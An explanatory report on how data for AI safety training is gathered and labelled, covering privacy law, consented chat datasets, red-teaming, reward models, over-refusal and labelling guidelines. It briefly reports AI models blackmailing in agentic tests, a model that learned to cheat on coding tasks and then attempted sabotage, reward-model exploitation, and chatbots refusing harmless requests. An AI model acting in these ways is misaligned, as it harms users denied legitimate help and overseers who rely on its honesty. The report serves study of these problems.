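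Data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions gets extra protection. A company that relies on legitimate interest to use such data also needs an exception, such as explicit consent. This is a serious difficulty for self-harm classifiers, because the messages most needed to train them are often health data.

The Board considers a trained model anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant, which is easier to show for a classifier than for a chatbot. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine the company, make it delete data or, in some cases, make it delete the model.

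Regulators and courts have since reached different results:

- In December 2024, Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT without first establishing a legal ground. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.
- In April 2025, Ireland's regulator opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X had already agreed to stop using posts it collected between May and August 2024.
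- In May 2025, a German appeals court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In a preliminary ruling, it accepted legitimate interest, partly because Meta had announced its plans and let users object.

The Cologne case concerned public posts, so it offers only limited support for using private conversations. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object to the use of their data.

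### People who never used the chatbot

Daniel has no account, so he cannot change any setting. If his sister opts out, that may protect him, unless a classifier flags the chat. The same is true of the colleagues, former partners and children whom other users describe.

Scraped text has a similar problem, which may be worse for harmful text because abuse often names its target. If a forum post threatens a woman and gives her address, a developer may send it to labellers and keep it as an example of violence or harassment. The developer rarely needs her real name for this. Replacing it with an invented one would protect her, provided that nothing else in the post identifies her, and the post would still help train the classifier to recognise threats.

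The GDPR covers these people too. A company that gets someone's personal data from another source must normally tell them, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Developers who collect data from billions of web pages can plausibly argue that they cannot contact everyone, so they publish general notices instead. The Board warned that people whose data is public do not necessarily expect it to be used to train AI. The Cologne court was more lenient, reasoning that the special protection for sensitive data about third parties would take effect only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove the data.

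That puts the burden on people who may not know that a developer has their data. Some find out from a chatbot's output. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT about himself. Its answer falsely described him as having murdered two of his sons, but gave his home town and number of children correctly. People can ask OpenAI to remove personal information from ChatGPT's answers, but blocking an answer does not remove what the model has learned.

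### Conversations shared with consent

For *WildChat*, published in 2024, Wenting Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT's models on the AI platform Hugging Face. Users first had to agree to let the researchers collect and share their chats. The collection contains about a million conversations in 68 languages, from more than 200,000 internet addresses. The researchers disguised the addresses and used software to remove personal details.

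In *WildChat*, at least one of two automated classifiers rated 10.5% of users' messages as toxic, which makes the collection useful for studying misuse. *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a similar collection from 2023, contains a million conversations with 25 models. Its creators used some of the conversations to train a moderation model and others to test how well models resisted attempts to get around their safeguards.

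These collections cannot fully replace production data. Visitors to Hugging Face are more likely than most people to work with AI, and free anonymous access may attract people who want to test a chatbot's limits. Someone who has just agreed to publish a conversation may be less likely to confide in the chatbot. The data could therefore contain plenty of deliberate misuse but too few of the long, intimate conversations in which people like Brooks came to harm.

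Consent does not solve every privacy problem. Mireshghallah's team found many of its examples of personal disclosure in *WildChat*. The people whom users mentioned had not consented, and nobody can recall every copy of a public dataset. *WildChat*'s creators later moved the toxic conversations into a version that researchers must request.

Asking people for their conversations afterwards could fill part of the gap. Brooks let Adler study his conversation once he had recovered, when he knew exactly what it contained. A company could ask other users to do the same, and pay them. It would still hear mainly from people who had recovered and were willing to talk about it.

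## Training on people's judgements of chatbot replies

Users' conversations show developers what people ask a chatbot, but not how it should reply. Labellers supply this information by writing good replies, ranking a model's replies, and red-teaming. Training on these judgements has made chatbots much less abusive, but it has also made them refuse some harmless requests. The good behaviour does not always carry over from conversation to the use of software tools.

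### Writing replies

A labeller who writes replies reads a prompt and the developer's instructions, then writes the answer an ideal chatbot would give. The developer trains the model to predict that answer from the prompt, token by token, as in pretraining.

Labellers often write the prompts too. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers write answers to roughly 12,700 training prompts. Labellers had also written 11,295 of those prompts, though many were variations on the same instruction. Answers to the labeller-written prompts were short, averaging 38 tokens.

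For safety training, labellers may write a prompt that they expect to produce a harmful reply, followed by the reply the model should give instead. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a chatbot it released openly, prints one such pair as an example. The prompt asks for a brutal "roast" of the user, full of swearing. The labeller's reply refuses and suggests constructive feedback. Many people would consider the request harmless fun, so training on this example could make a model too cautious.

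Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 written answers of all kinds, because the model's own answers were often as good as the labellers'. For safety, a few thousand written answers were enough. People can also recognise a better answer than they could write, so Meta moved most of its labelling effort to comparing answers.

### Ranking replies

InstructGPT's labellers saw a prompt and one reply at a time. They rated the reply from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it contained sexual content, denigrated a protected group or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the replies to that prompt from best to worst, with ties allowed. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier asked whether each reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because labellers had to guess how someone would use the text.

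Ranking produces many comparisons quickly. Four replies make 6 pairs and nine replies make 36. One mistake can also make more comparisons wrong. A labeller who ranks the worst of nine replies first gets eight pairs wrong.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler task that Anthropic used. Labellers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. They also marked how strongly they preferred it, and Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences.

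Meta's labellers also compared two replies, and in the safety task they recorded whether each was safe. The preference alone would not show whether either reply was good enough to send. Both replies were safe in 47% of the safety comparisons, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. In the remaining 35%, both were unsafe, so the labeller could only pick the less harmful one.

### Red-teaming

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had red-teamers try to make a model misbehave in a chat window. The red-teamers first read a warning about upsetting content and a short list of example topics. They wrote a sentence about what they planned to try, then talked to the model for about four turns, choosing the more harmful of two replies each time. At the end, they rated their success from 0 to 4 and submitted the rating with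 the conversation and their choices.

Anthropic reversed these choices to train a reward model, so that the reply the red-teamer had rejected counted as the better one. The 324 labellers, all in the United States, produced 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them as successful. The most common subjects included discrimination, hate speech and violence.

The collection is large but uneven. About 50 people produced 80% of the attacks, and some of them reused a template to finish more paid tasks in less time. No labeller attacked the model's ability to write code, and Anthropic's own staff found kinds of attack that worked but were missing from the data. The researchers doubted whether labellers could judge if a technical answer about weapons or drugs would work.

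Meta addressed the last problem by including specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and law among more than 350 red-teamers. It counted how many prompts per person per hour produced a reply that broke its rules. For its smallest model, that number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attacks and retraining. The model had become harder to attack successfully, at least with the methods these red-teamers knew.

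### How a reward model learns from a choice

A reward model reads a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a score. To compare replies A and B, let *d* be A's score minus B's. The model's estimate of the probability that a labeller will prefer A is the logistic function of that difference:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a larger gap between them moves it towards 0 or 1. The loss, which training is designed to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice.

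Suppose a user asks for a pirate story. Reply A keeps the captain's threat inside the story and scores 1.2, while reply B breaks off to threaten the user and scores −0.3. The difference is 1.5, so the model gives a probability of 0.82 that the labeller will choose A. The loss is 0.20 if the labeller chooses A and 1.70 if the labeller chooses B, perhaps by clicking the wrong button.

Training then changes the gap between the two scores. The strength of the change equals 1 minus the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, so it is 0.18 if the labeller chose A and 0.82 if the labeller chose B. The wrong label, B, therefore has about 4.5 times the effect of a correct one, in the opposite direction. With the scores at this gap, the developer needs four or five correct labels on similar pairs to cancel it out.

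Occasional random mistakes are tolerable if there are enough labels. If 10% of labellers choose B, the reward model ends up scoring A about 2.2 higher than B. If 30% choose B, A's lead shrinks to 0.85. Shared mistakes are worse. If most labellers reject any story that contains a threat, the reward model will learn to score a refusal clearly higher, and the chatbot will then learn to refuse similar requests that no labeller saw.

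Meta adjusted the formula to account for how strongly labellers preferred a reply. When a labeller called one reply "significantly better", training subtracted a margin from *d*, so the scores had to be further apart to give the same loss. A margin of 1 would raise the loss for correctly choosing A from 0.20 to 0.47, and the loss for wrongly choosing B from 1.70 to 2.58.

Meta's safety reward model matched labellers' preferences on 94% of the safety pairs in which they considered one reply significantly better, but on only 55% of the pairs they could barely separate, which is little better than chance.

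A chatbot can also learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. To measure this, Bai and colleagues divided their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a chatbot using one reward model and checked its replies with the other. The two gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training scored the replies too highly. Developers therefore penalise a chatbot for departing too far from its original behaviour, and collect new comparisons as its replies change.

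### What the early data achieved

The table compares the three best-documented early projects.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic (2022) | Llama 2 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written by labellers | About 13,000 | None | 27,540 |
| Preference data | Rankings of 4 to 9 replies for 33,000 prompts | About 118,000 pairs for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness | About 1.4 million pairs for both |
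| Reward models | One, mainly for helpfulness | One for both aims | One for helpfulness and one for safety |

About 40 contractors were enough to make InstructGPT far more useful than GPT-3. Labellers preferred the largest version's replies 85% of the time. The effect on toxicity was much weaker. InstructGPT produced 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but the difference disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3, which is unsurprising, since labellers had put helpfulness first during training.

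Labels about harm had a clearer effect. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, notes that the model trained on both sets of comparisons was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness alone. Fine-tuning also reduced the share of toxic replies from the largest Llama 2 model from 24.6% to 0.01% on ToxiGen, a test of hateful language about particular groups. Meta had deliberately left toxic text in the pretraining data, so it relied mostly on fine-tuning to reduce toxicity. The reduction reflects training on both written answers and comparisons, and the figures do not show how much each contributed.

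### Why helpfulness and harmlessness pull apart

Anthropic and Meta collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, which gave labellers a clearer task but produced two sets of labels that can conflict for the same reply. If a user asks for help planning a robbery, a detailed plan is the most helpful reply and one of the most harmful. The reply "I can't answer that" is harmless whatever the question, but it is never very helpful.

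When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on only the helpfulness comparisons or only the harmlessness comparisons, it did significantly worse than random guessing on the other set. Training on both worked much better, especially in large models. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and by 1.5% in the largest. Larger models may be better at identifying dangerous requests.

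Some of Anthropic's early chatbots recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly attributed this to their red-teaming task. Labellers always chose the more harmful reply, so the conversations became increasingly harmful and the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a dangerous request. The chatbot therefore learned to avoid harmful replies in the easiest way, which was to refuse.

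The researchers partly solved this by training on more prompts that asked for ordinary help. They also wanted labellers to choose the best reply in future, but in early trials people found it confusing to provoke a model and then reward it for behaving well.

Evasive replies can also make a chatbot seem safe without making it useful. Ganguli and colleagues tested a system that wrote 16 draft replies and showed red-teamers the two that the reward model scored as least harmful. It was the hardest to attack of the systems they tested, apparently because it dodged questions.

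*Llama 2* describes a different way to combine helpfulness and safety. Meta tagged prompts that were likely to produce unsafe replies. If a prompt was tagged, or a reply's safety score was below 0.15, the chatbot's reward came only from the safety model. Otherwise it came from the helpfulness model. In tests, 89% of the replies that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of all unsafe replies scored 0.15 or higher.

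### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because of a mistaken safety concern. Meta tested for it by keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and gradually adding up to 100,000 safety examples. The chatbot became much safer and its average helpfulness score barely changed, but it refused more harmless requests.

When trained on all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 prompts that Meta had chosen because they sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. A low average over ordinary prompts can therefore hide a serious problem for crime novelists, nurses and others who often have to write about drugs and violence.

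*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests why chatbots refuse harmless requests. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, but much of the wording in those requests is harmless, and the model learns to associate that wording with refusing too. If the word "captain" appeared mostly in requests for violent stories that labellers had refused, a chatbot might start refusing harmless stories about captains. A similar problem led OpenAI's 2022 classifier to treat the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful.

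According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), models can refuse harmless requests even when every safety label in their training data is correct, and researchers still have a limited understanding of why. Some remedies train the model to distinguish more sharply between harmful and harmless requests. Others adjust the internal numbers that lead it to refuse.

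Researchers now test for over-refusal with collections such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain harmless prompts that use alarming language. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures over-refusal as well as compliance with harmful requests. This matters because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests alone.

OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5 partly to reduce unnecessary refusals. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how an earlier model, o3, could be too strict and too lenient about the same information. It gave detailed instructions for igniting firework material when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused when the wording sounded more suspicious. OpenAI had trained o3 to respond according to the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise.

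For GPT-5, OpenAI scored each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and multiplied the two scores to get the reward. Suppose a user asks for a pirate story in which the captain accurately explains how to poison a crew. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Story with a working method | 0 | 1 | 0 |
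| Story that leaves the method vague | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Under this rule, the chatbot gets the highest reward for writing the story without the dangerous details. If it cannot safely meet any of the request, it can still get some reward for explaining why and suggesting an alternative.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. One was trained with the new method and the other was trained to refuse. Three to five people compared the models' replies to each of 2,000 real prompts on illicit behaviour. These raters judged 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

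The human ratings are better evidence of helpfulness than OpenAI's automated ones. The automated grader gave a flat refusal the lowest possible score, so a polite suggestion could raise a model's score even if the user had no use for it. The human reviewers also judged safety without seeing OpenAI's policy. But they had not written the prompts, so they could only guess what the users needed.

### Preference data in current models

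Companies still pay people to compare replies, as Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 confirms. Llama 2's total was 1.4 million pairs, but equivalent figures for the leading chatbots are hard to find, so outsiders cannot tell whether the number has fallen.

The safety training that Yuan and colleagues describe relies heavily on AI feedback. One model read OpenAI's policy and wrote example replies, and another model removed the unsafe ones. In their account, people wrote the policy and reviewed the finished models. Human judgement still shaped the result, but through a few written rules instead of many thousands of separate choices.

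Evidence is mixed on whether safety training carries over to new situations. Llama 2 learned to write detailed, safe replies from only a few thousand examples, many of them less detailed than the replies it went on to write. But training on conversations prepares a model poorly for work as an agent, in which it uses tools to run programs, edit files or send messages with little supervision.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, behaved well in most conversations but resorted to blackmail in some tests where they acted as agents. Anthropic later concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than accidental rewards for such behaviour. The vast majority of the safety training data was ordinary chat with no examples of tool use, so in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining.

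In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on such tasks. The model learned to cheat, and then attempted sabotage in other work. Safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but not when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training did help.

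The experiment started with a model with prior knowledge of how to cheat, so it cannot show how often this happens in normal training. But together with the Claude 4 findings, it suggests that collecting more comparisons of chat replies will not make an agent safe. Developers also need judgements of what the model does with its tools. A labeller making these judgements may have to check a long record of commands and file changes, which takes more time and expertise than choosing between two chat replies.

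## How labelling guidelines are written and changed

A developer's own staff usually write a policy on what counts as harmful, then turn it into instructions with examples for the labellers who compare chat replies or check an agent's commands. Some of these guidelines are public, and reporters have obtained others. They sometimes give opposite answers to the same kind of request. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public to suggest rules, but kept the final decision for themselves.

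### From policy to label

A policy describes in broad terms what a chatbot should and should not do. Under Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, for example, Gemini should not encourage or enable dangerous activities that would cause real-world harm. Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) reports that Google also explained its limits on erotic material and depictions of violence. A labeller would struggle to apply a policy this general to a fictional pirate captain who shouts "I will kill you".

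The next step is to write a taxonomy, like the one OpenAI used for its 2022 classifier. Markov and colleagues tried to minimise overlap between the taxonomy's categories, and found that its severity levels reduced disagreement between labellers.

The labelling guidelines then add definitions and worked examples. They might class a threat between fictional characters as a neutral depiction, but the same words sent to a neighbour as a threat.

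Developers also have to teach labellers the guidelines. For Sparrow, an experimental chatbot from DeepMind, labellers completed an interactive tutorial and answered questions that tested their understanding of it. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labellers partly by how closely their judgements matched those of its researchers. The researchers later answered the labellers' questions in a shared chat room. All 19 labellers who replied to a survey agreed that the instructions were clear, but about half the team did not reply.

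OpenAI held regular calibration sessions to address gaps in the labelling guidelines for its moderation classifier. Researchers reviewed ambiguous items and items on which outside annotators and OpenAI's auditors had disagreed. They then revised the instructions, mostly by adding examples and defining borderline cases more precisely.

Some labellers might mark a pirate story in which the captain threatens a real politician as a neutral depiction because it is fiction, while others mark it as a threat because the politician is real. The developer might decide that threats against living people always count and add the story to the guidelines as an example. Someone should then recheck similar stories that labellers have already judged. Otherwise the classifier will learn from labels made under both the old rule and the new one.

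### One rule or many opinions

A developer can ask labellers to apply its rule or give their own opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. They argue that dataset creators should choose one deliberately, because a mixture neither records the range of opinion nor applies one rule consistently.

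An experiment tested the difference by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal feelings, another received detailed guidelines, and the third received only a short definition of hate speech. In the last column, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement.

| What labellers received | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
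|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not improve agreement. People who received it apparently relied on their own views, and they disagreed about much the same posts as the group that had been asked for their own views. A developer who wants consistent labels therefore has to write detailed guidelines. However, the experiment measured only whether people agreed, and detailed guidelines can also lead everyone to agree on a bad rule.

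Prescriptive guidelines suit a classifier that has to enforce one company's policy, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends them for content moderation. When two labellers disagree, either one has made a mistake or the guidelines are unclear, and the developer can fix either problem. If the company publishes the guidelines, outsiders can also read them and object. The main difficulty is deciding whose view becomes the rule. If nobody from a minority group helps to write the guidelines, they may ignore that group's experience, and labellers who follow them will consistently do the same.

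Descriptive labelling is better for finding out what different people consider harmful. Studies that Röttger and colleagues cite found that LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely than others to rate social media comments as toxic. People in eight countries differed widely over sexually explicit language but agreed that support for mass murder was very harmful. A company could use such results to see which of its rules will be controversial, and where.

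Collecting many judgements on each item is expensive, because a fair picture of opinion on a single item may need dozens or even hundreds of people. One study collected judgements from 641 people but could cover only 15 items. It is also hard to tell a sincere minority opinion from a careless answer. If the developer then reduces the answers to a majority vote, it loses the information about disagreement that it paid to collect.

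Much preference data falls between the two approaches. In 2022 Anthropic mostly let its labellers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. That approach is descriptive, but Anthropic used the answers to train a single reward model. Röttger and colleagues would probably count this as the mixture they warn against. In Anthropic's defence, it was testing a training method, not trying to define ideal behaviour. Labellers who interpret the words themselves can also object to harms that no guideline writer foresaw.

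### A question to OpenAI with no recorded answer

In March 2022, a Sama labeller in Kenya read a sexually explicit story about a comic-book character. The character clearly did not consent at first but later seemed to take part willingly. The labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label the story as sexual violence, according to documents seen by Perrigo. The document contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

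She seems to have understood what happened in the story, so her question was more about the guidelines. The table shows how four possible instructions would answer it.

| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the most severe act anywhere in the passage | Sexual violence |
| Judge the passage by how it ends | Possibly ordinary erotica |
| Judge only the excerpt on the screen | Depends on where the excerpt starts |
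| Give your own opinion | A range of answers, with no single correct label |

A rule about age would come before any of these. If the story presented the character as a child, it would belong in the category for sexual content involving minors, regardless of how it depicted consent.

The start of the story fits the level for potentially illegal sexual acts in the taxonomy that OpenAI later published, but the definition has no rule for a passage that changes halfway through.

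The first instruction in the table is probably the best for a classifier. Judging by the ending would teach it that an assault becomes acceptable if the victim later responds. But labellers following the first instruction would give the same label to a long chapter of a serious novel that briefly describes a rape. A developer could avoid this by having labellers mark the relevant sentences, or by adding a separate label for context.

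Without an answer, the labeller had to guess or leave the item. Even if OpenAI had answered her, other labellers could still have guessed differently about similar stories unless it had also added the case to everyone's guidelines.

### What the published documents decide

The next table compares five documents. The first three guided labellers in 2022. The other two, OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025 version) and Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026 version), describe how the finished chatbot should behave. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would also use the Model Spec as guidelines for the people who provide human feedback. Both companies now also train models directly on written principles, which a later section covers.

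| Document | Who wrote it | Sexual content | Hateful content | Violent content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT instructions | OpenAI researchers | Harmful if the user did not ask for it | No denigrating or biased language about groups | No promoting violence; other violent content harmful if the user did not ask for it |
| Sparrow rules | DeepMind researchers | No sexually aggressive comments | No stereotypes, hate or harassment | No threats |
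| Anthropic's 2022 instructions | Anthropic researchers | Labeller decides | Labeller decides | Labeller decides |
| Model Spec | OpenAI staff | Never involving minors; erotica only in suitable contexts, such as some creative work | None aimed at protected groups, even in fiction; critical discussion allowed | Extreme gore only in suitable contexts |
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic staff, led by the philosopher Amanda Askell | Absolute ban on child sexual abuse material; otherwise judgement | Judgement, with weight on equal treatment and protecting vulnerable groups | Judgement; businesses can allow violent fiction |

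The InstructGPT entries come from the instructions for OpenAI's final evaluation, which put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks. Labellers could still prefer a much more helpful reply if it was only slightly more harmful and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical advice. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that labellers ask themselves which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant. This question is easy to remember, but labellers may answer it differently, since a novelist and a parent might want very different assistants.

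DeepMind took almost the opposite approach in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022), dividing good behaviour into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". The researchers drew on published work about harmful language and asked an in-house lawyer about the rules on legal, medical and financial advice. In one task, a labeller saw a single rule, tried to make the chatbot, Sparrow, break it and then judged whether it had. Labellers could learn each rule quickly because it made sense by itself, and their answers showed which kind of harm had occurred.

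Short rules leave out exceptions, though. If Sparrow wrote the pirate story, a labeller would have to decide whether the captain's threat counted as a threatening statement by Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues acknowledged that labellers sometimes disagreed about violations. They described the rules as incomplete and needing substantial expansion before use in a real product.

The Model Spec is much longer and relies heavily on examples of good and bad replies. It also ranks instructions, so a user can change some defaults but not others. For example, a user can ask the chatbot for a playful roast, a request much like the one Meta's labeller refused in the Llama 2 example, but no user can unlock sexual content involving minors.

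Anthropic's constitution has only a few absolute rules. For most other requests, Claude is meant to weigh the possible harm against benefits such as education and creative expression. If a user wants a pirate story with a realistic poisoning, Claude should consider both the value of the fiction and the chance that someone could use the method. Anthropic gives Claude more specific guidelines in some areas, but not all of them are public. An outsider can therefore learn what Anthropic wants Claude to consider without being able to predict what Claude will refuse.

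### What leaked guidelines show

The most detailed leaked rules come from Meta. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries an August 2025 Reuters investigation, describes a document of more than 200 pages. The document defined what Meta's staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

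The document allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children and to praise a child's attractiveness, within limits. It banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of protected characteristics, such as an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It allowed images of adults being punched or kicked, but not images of gore or death.

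Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It told Reuters that the examples about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and removed them. It had not changed other passages that Reuters had asked about, and it did not comment on the example about race. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* describes newer guidelines for contractors, which Business Insider obtained. They ban romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, but still let a chatbot discuss abuse.

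If Meta's explanation is right, its policy banned sexualised roleplay with minors while the examples allowed something close to it. Labellers faced with such a conflict will probably follow the examples, because these look most like the items they judge. Several departments had approved the document, so approval by senior staff does not guarantee that anyone has checked every example against the policy.

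Data vendors also write guidelines. Futurism summarises an Inc. magazine report on Surge AI's safety guidelines, which were last updated in July 2024. The guidelines mostly use pairs of similar requests to show what a chatbot should refuse and what it can answer. For example, it should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people want to push an agenda on others, but it should tell a joke about gay people if the joke is not insulting. It should not answer a direct question about how to break into an office building, but it can explain in general terms how burglars avoid security.

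Labellers can learn a distinction faster from such pairs than from a definition. The pairs also show how much companies differ: Surge's guidelines rejected a hostile essay about gay people, while Meta's permitted a demeaning paragraph about Black people. A labeller who worked on both projects would have had to reward the kind of reply for Meta that was wrong under Surge's guidelines.

Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research". It said the examples were deliberately provocative because models need to learn what danger looks like. The reported update in July 2024 suggests that someone was still maintaining the document then, but the update does not prove that labellers used the document on a client's chatbot.

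A developer may not know what its vendor has written. When Surge's list of websites for its work on Claude leaked, Anthropic said that the vendor had created it "without our involvement". Anthropic had not known the list existed, according to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. Other documents showed that Surge was also working to help Claude avoid offensive statements. If Anthropic's account is correct, a vendor can make decisions that affect a chatbot's training and that the developer has not reviewed.

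### When the rules change during the work

Some of the best evidence of changing rules comes from people who rate Gemini's answers for GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. In *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, Tangermann relays 2025 accounts from raters of tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines. One rater did not know how or why Google was using the work. Another, Rachel Sawyer, received no warning that the job would include distressing content.

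Google replied that outside feedback from raters helps it measure how well its systems work, but that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". This does not rule out an indirect effect, for instance if engineers change a model because raters scored it poorly.

GlobalLogic's raters used to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, in subjects such as coding or mathematics. In December 2024, Android Authority reported, following TechCrunch, that new guidelines told them not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge. TechCrunch found that the guidelines told them to rate the parts they understood and note what they did not. They could still skip harmful content that required a special consent form.

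The new rule may have produced useful ratings of tone and style, but it also meant that a rater with no medical training could judge part of an answer about medicine. Anyone who combined ratings from before and after the change without also using the notes would be mixing specialists' judgements with those of people who were partly guessing.

Rules about user-supplied text are especially sensitive to small changes in wording. Suppose a woman pastes in an abusive message from a colleague and asks for a translation so she can report it. A strict ban on slurs would make the chatbot refuse or soften the translation, which would spoil her evidence. But if the chatbot may repeat anything a user types, someone can paste in a racist paragraph and ask for a more persuasive version.

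OpenAI instructed labellers in one InstructGPT test to rate toxicity twice, once for how toxic the output was and once for whether it was more or less toxic than they would expect from the user's text. The Model Spec generally lets a chatbot translate or analyse sensitive text from the user, but not produce hateful content under the pretext of such a task. Since December 2024, Google's public policy on generative AI has allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, and where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. To apply such an exception, a labeller needs to know why the user is asking, which the prompt may not reveal.

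### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. In this experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, they could propose rules and vote on other people's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

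The researchers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements, kept those with support across the two main opinion groups, and reworded them as training principles. About half of the resulting public constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. This suggests that a developer can use rules from the public without making a chatbot worse, although the models were small and the test covered only some kinds of bias.

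If labelling guidelines require broad agreement, the process of writing them will drop divisive statements and tend to leave contested matters, such as erotica and offensive jokes, to the company. Almost everyone can support a rule that a chatbot should be fair, but labellers need the most help with the contested matters.

Anthropic used little of the public constitution in its products. For Claude 3, released in 2024, it added a principle on disability rights from the experiment. For the 2026 constitution, it asked for comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but its staff wrote the text and decide when to change it.

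OpenAI's collective-alignment project, published in August 2025, asked people to judge replies instead of abstract rules. More than 1,000 participants from several countries ranked four possible replies to each prompt in a set about contested values and explained their choices. Their rankings mostly agreed with those of a model that applied the Model Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI used the participants' explanations to draft possible changes to the Spec, and its staff decided which to accept.

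This method is closer to a labeller's real task, and it can expose a rule that sounds sensible but leads to answers people dislike. It also gave OpenAI a lot of control, because the company chose the prompts and interpreted the disagreements. A thousand people are too few to represent the views of each of many countries.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, mostly clarifications, and postponed or rejected others. For example, participants favoured letting consenting adults generate erotica. OpenAI said this fitted its intended direction but needed more research and product work first. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica from that December, but the company later postponed the plan.

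## Checking labels and auditing the data

Some labels will be wrong even when a developer writes its guidelines carefully. Developers can measure how often labellers agree, but agreement can be high even when labellers have missed all the harmful text. Labellers also disagree for reasons other than carelessness, so a developer has to decide which disagreements to correct. Outsiders have found many doubtful labels in the datasets that companies have released, but they can rarely examine the data used to train current chatbots.

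### Why plain agreement misleads

About 0.17% of the items in OpenAI's random sample of production data were hateful. A labeller who marked every item as not hateful would be right about 99.83% of the time but would miss all the hateful ones.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-annotator agreement, corrects for this. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement that chance would produce, then:

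κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

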